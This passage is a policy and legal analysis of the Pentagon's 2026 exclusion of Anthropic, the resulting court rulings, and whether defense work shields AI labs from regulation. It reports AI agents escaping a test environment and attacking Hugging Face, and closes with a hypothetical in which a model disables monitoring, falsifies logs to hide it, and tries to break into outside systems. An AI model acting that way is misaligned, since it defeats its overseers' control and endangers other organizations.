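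Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The Pentagon's main reason was that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how to use military technology, within the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence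 that the company had tried to stop it.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the Pentagon's position without accusing Anthropic of bad intentions. It argues that a vendor's ability to withhold critical technology, or place conditions on it, can create an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

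That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, since a commander cannot renegotiate a software license during a battle. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to switch. The legal dispute was over whether the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude and formally label Anthropic a security risk.

### February 27, 2026

Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

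On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that access. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and went further than Trump. He said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The military's suppliers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which provide much of the world's cloud computing. Taken literally, his order could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon contract.

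Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But on March 4, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The negotiations ended without a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

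Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The contract amendment that The Intercept later obtained also dates from February 27. Hegseth was therefore not just bargaining when he claimed to have other vendors.

OpenAI and the Pentagon said their arrangement included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called it "safety theater" and said that much of what the two had said about these issues was untrue. He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so the memo is poor evidence of what the layer could do. Still, technical safeguards and contractual prohibitions do limit a customer in different ways. If a customer breaks a contractual prohibition, the supplier has grounds for a legal complaint. A technical safeguard may stop the model from doing the task, but the customer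 can still seek the same result elsewhere.

Anthropic's refusal would have given it much more bargaining power with the Pentagon if every lab had insisted on the same two restrictions. Once one lab accepted terms the Pentagon liked, the others knew they could lose the work by refusing and still not prevent the use they objected to.

### The two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies or other enemies might tamper with equipment for military networks. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, was created by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but the differences decided the cases.

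| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court ruling in 2026 | Designation unlawful (California, August 27) | Designation lawful (Washington, September 25) |
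| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction blocks it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Under § 3252, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also explain this to Congress. The law doesn't require the hearing that a contractor normally gets before debarment. The California judge thought Congress probably left this requirement out because most of the intended targets were foreign and had no right to due process.

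### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. She found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit § 3252, because an adversary who subverts a system acts covertly and Anthropic had openly stated its terms of sale. She also wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms.

The technical evidence also favored Anthropic. The company cannot change or shut down a Claude model once it has delivered the model to a national security system. Any update has to come as a new version, which the Pentagon and its partners test before it replaces the old one. By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped most of its argument about secret access and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company.

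Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic high-level clearances while the two restrictions were in force. In his memorandum, Michael then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising its risk level. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin found that it had not shown this.

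Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had asserted, without real analysis, that milder measures were unavailable. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use its ordinary powers to stop buying Claude.

### The Washington ruling

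In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the challenge to it. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon acquires AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

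In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" broadly, as not requiring bad intent. He reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

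The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It ruled that Anthropic could contest the designation afterward, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. It disagreed with Lin on free speech, though it considered much the same history. The Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety, and the majority found that the Pentagon acted in 2026 because of the contract dispute, not because of what Anthropic had said.

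Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. Otherwise, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

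The two courts focused partly on different kinds of restriction. Lin emphasized a usage policy that Anthropic could not enforce, while the D.C. Circuit emphasized what the company had trained into the model. The D.C. Circuit also cited occasions when Claude had declined government tasks. In both cases, the government raised an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

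If the majority's reading stands, it could affect safety rules as well as contracts. Labs train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a future rule might require such training. The government could treat those same refusals as a supply-chain risk if they interfered with military work. The court did not decide whether a lab could defend itself by citing a legal duty. National Law Review suggests that even ordinary commercial features, such as the ability to cut off a customer who does not pay, could qualify as risks under the ruling.

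On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, saying that the company's position strengthened the country's global lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

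On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

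### How hard Claude was to replace

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury Department removed it within a week. A company that used Claude for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competing model. These examples suggest agencies could replace Claude quickly where staff used it as a general assistant, although the speed of the bans does not show how well the agencies worked afterward.

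Replacing Claude in military systems took longer. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months, and its chief information officer ordered Claude's removal from all systems within 180 days. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the contract talks collapsed. Trade associations told the California court that some contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

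In April the administration was reportedly letting employees and contractors continue to use Claude because of Lin's first injunction, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. Continued use after March is therefore partly a sign of dependence and partly a result of the litigation.

In November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or in its supply chain. His answer does not rule out other uses, but it suggests that the military had replaced Claude in its most sensitive work within about nine months. He also said Anthropic's terms had prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a much longer list than the two restrictions in the court record.

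The six-month transition helps explain how the Pentagon could exclude a supplier it needed. If the supplier keeps delivering until a replacement is ready, the government avoids much of the disruption in the earlier inequality. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and Trump threatened it with prosecution if it did not. The government could not have replaced SpaceX in six months.

Exclusion also hurt Anthropic less than the company had feared. It told the California court that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute. In November, with the § 4713 designation still in force, the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul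 dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lin had blocked the ban on all commercial activity months earlier, so the debut does not show that Anthropic could have survived the harshest version of the penalty.

### What the exclusion means for the protection argument

The case shows that a lab is not safe just because the military has built its model into classified work. Anthropic was the first frontier lab on classified networks, and it had the clearances, the contract and satisfied users. The government still excluded it, during a war in which the military was using its model.

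But Anthropic had not broken a safety rule. The Pentagon excluded it for trying to limit what the military could do, and a lab that accepted every Pentagon demand would have given officials no such reason to act. The case is therefore compatible with a narrower kind of protection, in which the government shields cooperative suppliers and punishes the others. On this view, the Pentagon might still support a cooperative lab that filed a late incident report in California.

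Anthropic's exclusion does not test that possibility. A test would require a case in which a cooperative lab broke a safety rule and defense officials either intervened or stayed out. The exclusion does show that any such protection would depend on the customer, who could withdraw it within days. Lockheed's protection in Congress is more durable because a defense secretary cannot withdraw it.

The objection about the buyer's power has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a government with more control over a lab would use it to make the lab safer. In this dispute, the Pentagon used its control to demand fewer restrictions. A buyer wants a product that does what it asks, whereas safety rules mostly protect people outside the sale. These interests can overlap, since the military does not want unreliable models either, but an official with power over a lab as a customer may have no interest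 in enforcing California's reporting rules.

The punishment may also discourage labs from supporting regulation. In his internal memo, Amodei listed Anthropic's support for AI regulation and its failure to support Trump among the reasons for its treatment. He was an interested party, and the D.C. Circuit found no connection between the company's advocacy and the designation. Other companies could still decide that public disagreement is too risky. Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If labs speak less freely about the dangers of their models, legislators lose a source of information they need to write good rules.

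### Informal review before release

While one part of the government was excluding Anthropic, others were learning about its next model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available outside the company. On April 7 it announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It later gave government partners access and committed substantial free help to national security customers.

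Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. Press reports from around that time, cited in the California ruling, said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling. Lin saw these contacts as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its products.

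Officials who learned from such a briefing that a model could break into important networks might ask the lab to delay its release or limit who could use it. A lab that depended on federal customers, or feared a designation, would find the request hard to refuse even if no law supported it.

This does not amount to safety regulation. The California ruling describes no duty to brief officials, no standard that Mythos had to meet and no penalty for releasing it anyway. It also doesn't describe officials approving, delaying or changing the release. Developers could challenge an order under the proposed FRONTIER Act in court, but informal pressure gives them no order to challenge, and the public may never learn about it.

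The Mythos briefings look more like a bargain. Anthropic gave officials information, access and free assistance, and in return got a chance to repair its relations with the government and win new users for the model. Either side could stop cooperating, but the government was in a stronger position because it could exclude the company.

Early access could replace regulation if officials decided it gave them enough information and opposed binding rules for that reason. The Mythos episode does not show that this has happened. Early access would still be a poor substitute, because the agencies that assess the danger may also want to use the capability. An intelligence agency might value a model that is good at finding software flaws for the same reason a regulator would worry about its release. An agency with no plans to use the model would be better placed to judge the risk to everyone else.

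### Congress as a check on contractors

Congress can also put conditions on the companies it pays. The Senate proposed limiting contractors' stock buybacks in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which usually benefits shareholders, with money it could spend on factories or research. A limit would restrict the prime contractors without interrupting any deliveries, so the government's dependence on them gives legislators little reason to oppose it. A proposal is much weaker evidence than a law, but it shows that senators may still want to control how a company uses its profits when the government buys its weapons.

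The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that comes closer to a safety rule. The bill concerns incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Under such a rule, a lab would have to report incidents because of its defense work, and selling more to the military could bring it under more regulation.

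## Separating the effect of defense work from lobbying and political favor

A lab that supplies the Pentagon may escape a penalty for reasons unrelated to that work. The labs also lobby, some of their founders and investors give to campaigns, and some technology executives are close to the president. Showing that defense work protects labs from regulation requires evidence that officials were lenient because of the defense work.

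The most convincing evidence would be a comparison of two labs that broke the same safety rule and differed only in their work for the military. If officials were easier on the military supplier, its defense work would probably be the reason. There is no such pair in the labs' short history, so the available evidence is weaker. Officials may treat a lab differently after it gains or loses a defense role, as Anthropic did. There may also be records of officials discussing military supply when deciding on a penalty, as there are of defense secretaries asking the Justice Department to spare AT&T.

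### Five other explanations

Lobbying is the most obvious alternative explanation for lenient treatment. If it is the cause, companies that lobby heavily should be treated leniently whether or not they sell to the military. Campaign money should matter most to elected politicians, so it explains a legislator's vote better than a procurement official's waiver.

Officials may also go easy on a company because so many people have invested in it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is worth close to $6 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and a penalty that frightened its shareholders could reduce retirement savings across the country. The government may even become an investor. Kommersant's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, mentions press accounts that the Trump administration had discussed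 taking stakes in leading AI companies. A government that owned shares in a lab would lose money by punishing it, even if the military never used the lab's models.

If a lab is protected because of its ties to the president, the protection should come from the White House and the agencies it controls, and it should last only as long as those ties. If officials dislike regulation in general, they would oppose many kinds of rules, regardless of which companies the rules covered.

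Defense work may protect a lab partly through lobbying and political favor. If a Pentagon contract gets a lab's lobbyists a better hearing in Congress, for example, the contract protects the lab through lobbying. A study that compared only labs with equal lobbying budgets would miss that part of the effect.

### Whether contracts or connections come first

Even a strong link between defense contracts and political connections doesn't show which caused the other. In *The Lion's Share* (Journal of Law and Economics, 2023), Ağca and Igan studied this using the increase in defense spending caused by the attacks of September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan, which was unrelated to any contractor's lobbying. Total defense contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion the following year, and they compared how much contracts grew for firms with and without political connections.

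| Type of connection | Growth in contracts, connected firms | Growth in contracts, other defense firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 47% | 11% |
| Campaign contributions | 40% | 12% |
| Board members with Pentagon ties | 55% | 14% |

If two firms had started with contracts of equal value, the one that lobbied would have ended up with about a third more (1.47 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 1.32), which matches the article's main estimate. For a firm with the median $1.9 million in contracts before the attacks, the difference was around $660,000.

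Ağca and Igan tested whether better firms simply win more contracts and also have more money for lobbyists. They found instead that, among firms that lobbied, the smaller ones and those with worse operating results gained more. Lobbying was also worth more where contracts received less scrutiny. Favoritism is the most likely explanation, but lobbyists may also have helped firms write better bids or given officials useful information. The economists caution that they cannot identify a causal link from their data.

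Their findings make it risky to infer that Pentagon work protects a lab that also has political allies in Washington, because those allies may have come first and helped it win the work. OpenAI and Google, for example, were asking the White House for relief from state laws months before they signed their 2025 Pentagon agreements.

Contracts can also lead to lobbying. *Doing More for Less?* (Ağca, Igan and colleagues, 2025) examines the automatic federal budget cuts of March 2013, which reduced some accounts and spared others by a fixed formula. Contractors with little exposure to the cuts reduced their lobbying by around 12 percent, while those with the most exposure increased theirs by 1 percent. A company with government business at risk apparently keeps lobbying even when money is short. An AI lab might likewise build up a Washington office to defend its Pentagon work and later use it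 against a safety bill. But the exposed contractors focused their lobbying on federal agencies, which award contracts, whereas Congress would decide on a safety bill.

Evidence about campaign donations is weaker. Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment* (2022) examined members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees who voted on raising the defense budget above the president's request. Those who voted yes had received an average of $151,722 from the defense sector during that election cycle, compared with $42,967 for those who voted no. Combining the two chambers exaggerates the gap, because senators received much more than House members and 25 of the 26 senators voted yes. Among House members alone, the averages in the same data are about $71,000 for those who voted yes and $42,000 for those who voted no. Donors may also have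 preferred members who already supported larger budgets.

### OpenAI and Anthropic before the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, allows a useful comparison of a lab with a defense role and a lab that had lost its role. By September 2026, OpenAI was supplying classified networks, while the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. Models from both companies had recently gotten out of control and tried to enter other organizations' systems.

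On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It demanded records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

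The FTC has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic much alike, though it would probably have been gentler with OpenAI if defense work protected a lab from investigation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* points out, so he has ties to the administration. In September he suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

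But a subpoena doesn't interrupt military supply, so the Pentagon had little reason to object. The FTC could still treat the two labs differently when it decides whether to sue or settle. It has not said whether it found any violations.

The administration treated the labs differently when it was worried about new models. In June 2026 it demanded that Anthropic limit access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and it later lifted the restrictions. Kommersant also mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's better standing with the Pentagon may explain why it received a milder request instead of a demand, but officials may simply have considered Anthropic's models more dangerous. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which also draws on the Financial Times, gives cybersecurity as the government's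 reason for halting the Fable launch.

### Six companies compared

Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia are examples of other combinations of defense work and political treatment. Nvidia supplies chips to the labs and is not usually counted as a frontier lab, but it shares their interest in how the government controls AI.

| Company | Defense role | Investigators and lawmakers | President and his agencies |
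|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prototype agreement in 2025; classified networks in 2026 | FTC subpoena; Senate inquiry; lawsuit by eight state attorneys general | White House reportedly asked it to delay a model |
| Google | Prototype agreement in 2025; classified networks in 2026 | FTC studied its partnership with Anthropic in 2024 | Included in the White House accord |
| xAI | Prototype agreement in 2025; its owner, SpaceX, on classified networks in 2026 | Colorado replaced the law xAI was challenging | Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit |
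| Anthropic | First frontier lab on classified networks; excluded in 2026 | FTC subpoena | Pentagon exclusion; temporary limits on two models |
| Meta | Not among the eight companies cleared for classified networks in May 2026 | FTC appealed after losing an antitrust case | Included in the White House accord |
| Nvidia | Classified-network agreement in 2026 | Both parties sought tighter chip controls | Approved chip sales to China; Trump backed its chief executive |

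Defense suppliers appear among both the favored and the investigated companies, so supplying the military does not guarantee gentle treatment. The table cannot rule out an effect, though, because the companies differ in too many other ways. The Justice Department's help for xAI, for example, could reflect xAI's Pentagon work, SpaceX's rockets, Elon Musk's relationship with the president or the administration's dislike of the Colorado law. Meta has the smallest defense role in the table, but it also spends heavily on lobbying, so comparing it with OpenAI does not isolate the effect of defense work.

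No statistical method could separate the effects of at least six possible causes with only six companies. All the federal decisions of 2026 also came under one president, who intervenes personally in companies' affairs. The next president might protect defense suppliers more consistently, or less. A better study would need many more companies, several administrations and, ideally, defense contracts that companies gained or lost for reasons unrelated to politics.

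### xAI and the Colorado law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination when AI systems influence decisions such as who gets a job, a mortgage or health care. Companies would also have had to manage the risks and assess their systems every year. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law would force it to redesign its Grok model to fit the state's view of fairness. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, in what was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's December 2025 order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026)).

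According to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27 with the agreement of the state attorney general's office. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1 and passed it within eight days, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The new law, which applies from January 2027, requires companies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but drops the duty of care to prevent discrimination and the requirement for annual assessments.

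xAI, which had Pentagon work, sued Colorado over its AI law, the Justice Department took the company's side, and the state weakened the law within weeks. This seems to fit the argument that defense work protects AI labs, but the department gave other reasons for joining the suit. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to favor some groups over others. The department also claimed in its complaint that the law threatened the country's position as "the global AI leader", as Prentzel (2026) reported in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*. That concern applies to the whole industry, and the department stressed the burden on small businesses and start-ups, few of which supply the military.

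Trump had objected to laws of this kind in his December 2025 order, so the administration had a reason to challenge this one no matter who sued. However, a suit by Musk's company may have been more attractive to join.

The lawsuits may also have influenced the legislature less than their timing suggests. Before xAI sued, Colorado had already postponed the law, and Governor Jared Polis had convened a working group to rewrite it. The suits probably hurried the legislators and strengthened the law's opponents, but no court ruled on whether the law was valid. The events in Colorado are only indirect evidence about safety rules, since a law against discrimination in hiring raises different objections from a duty to report dangerous incidents.

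### Trump's support for Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026, during the counterintelligence scandal that renewed the debate over chip exports. The board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that it reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

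Defense work is a poor explanation for Trump's intervention, because Nvidia could have kept selling chips to the military under another chief executive. Friendship and concern about the stock market explain it better. Huang had built a close relationship with Trump and had lobbied for months before the administration approved the H200 sales to China. Nvidia also lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned.

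An earlier episode more closely resembles the lenient enforcement that the protection argument predicts. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarize, Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the department then handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure. Even if Nvidia influenced the case, the account does not link that influence to supplying the military. The Commerce Department later restricted Megaspeed's access to US technology, but only after the scandal became public.

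### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, all six companies in the table joined an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The promises are voluntary, and the accord gives regulators no legal means to enforce them.

If Trump had offered this gentler form of oversight as a reward for defense work, he would have had little reason to include Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, or Meta. A preference for self-regulation across the industry explains the list of signatories better. The accord did not protect the signatories from federal investigators either, since the FTC confirmed its inquiry the next day.

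### Congressional inquiries and inaction

Congress and the president have different reasons for protecting a company, and in 2026 Congress sometimes acted against companies the president favored. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An outside assessment found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had let the tests continue and asked 16 questions about this and other incidents (Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026)). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models.

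Hawley voted for the larger defense budget in 2022 as a member of the Armed Services Committee, and Public Citizen lists $100,556 in defense-sector contributions to him during that election cycle. His support for military spending evidently did not stop him from investigating a military supplier. However, OpenAI was not yet a Pentagon contractor in 2022, and Boeing's aircraft plants matter more to Missouri than a lab in San Francisco does.

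Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, doubts that Hawley's inquiry will lead to serious regulation. House members had asked OpenAI to provide internal incident logs by August 24, but the company provided only some of them, a week late. Most AI regulation bills had not even received a committee vote. Hawley's inquiry shows that a defense supplier can face hostile questions from Congress, but asking them is much easier for legislators than passing a binding law.

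But Congress was slow to regulate technology companies long before the labs worked for the Pentagon. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard, notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has repeatedly stalled. Congress also did little to follow a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, although a Congress determined to help the industry would have had reason to provide the money. Disagreement and inertia seem to account for much of Congress's inaction.

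Support in Congress for restricting Nvidia's chip sales grew after the company took on more defense work, the opposite of what the protection argument predicts. Lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. Nvidia then signed its agreement for classified networks in May 2026, and by November the House leaders of both parties supported putting chip restrictions in the next bill. The scandal explains much of this change, but Nvidia's larger defense role did not prevent it. Trump could more easily help Huang keep his job than stop Congress from wanting to restrict Nvidia's exports.

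### What lobbying and campaign money explain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million in total. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to different ways of accounting for lobbying. By POGO's count, spending rose 22 percent from the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent from a year earlier.

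Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Meta spent $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, the most of any large technology company (Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026)). These sums are modest compared with the more than $120 million the defense sector spent on lobbying in 2022, according to Ağca and Igan.

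Lobbying spending does not predict how the government treats a company much better than defense work does. Anthropic outspent OpenAI but remained excluded from Pentagon work. Meta spent more than either, yet in January 2026 the FTC announced an appeal in its case against the company's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. But harsh treatment can cause lobbying, because a company in trouble has more reason to hire lobbyists. Anthropic's high spending may therefore be a response to its exclusion, and it could have fared worse without lobbyists.

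The filings list subjects such as child safety and export controls, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject does not show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision. Anthropic has supported some AI regulation, so not all its spending should be counted as opposition to safety rules.

The AI industry can use campaign money to threaten individual legislators. By November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, had collected more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes its first announced target as Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. The group said such laws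 would help China win the AI race. Meta had two similar committees, despite its smaller defense role. The industry can therefore pressure state legislators without the Pentagon's help, though New York still enacted the RAISE Act.

### The November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general can bring their own cases against AI companies, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October for alleged violations of consumer protection law.

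The new Congress will provide a partial test of these explanations. The labs' defense roles will probably change little in January, but ties to Trump will be worth less in committees that Democrats control. If Congress then becomes much tougher on all the companies, party politics will be a more likely explanation for the earlier leniency than the military's dependence on the labs. If Democrats investigate Meta aggressively but spare OpenAI and Google after hearing from the Pentagon, the argument that defense work protects labs will look stronger.

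Companies can change their political connections when control of Congress changes. Ağca and colleagues cite research showing that after Republicans won both chambers in 1994, companies with board members connected to Republicans gained government contracts, while those connected to Democrats lost them. Nvidia has already sought Democratic lobbyists, according to Lau and colleagues.

Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia, the administration's export decisions and how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but they have not agreed on who will do it. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. The elections change less in the executive branch, where Trump will still control the Pentagon and the Justice Department.

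## Legal exemptions that defense work can open in safety rules

An official who goes easy on a lab because the Pentagon needs it still has the power to punish the lab, and the next official may use that power. If a safety rule legally exempts the lab's military work, regulators cannot apply the rule to that work, whatever they think of the lab, and an election does not change this unless legislators change the rule. A lab can also rely on an exemption in court, but it has no legal claim to an official's continued leniency.

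Defense work could give an AI lab six legal ways to avoid following a safety rule or paying for harm. Federal preemption would be broader than any of them, but it would help every lab, whether or not it worked for the military. The New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

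### An incident in shared training

A hypothetical example shows how each route would affect a lab. In 2028, a California lab with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a base model, the general model behind its products. The lab pays for the training with its own money and uses more than 10^26 computing operations. It plans a public version for customers in the United States and Europe, and a classified version, trained further on Pentagon data, that will run only on military networks.

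Late in the base training, before the two versions diverge, the model disables a monitoring program and falsifies the logs to hide this. It then tries to break into computers outside the lab. Engineers stop it before anyone is hurt, correct the behavior as well as they can, and finish both versions.

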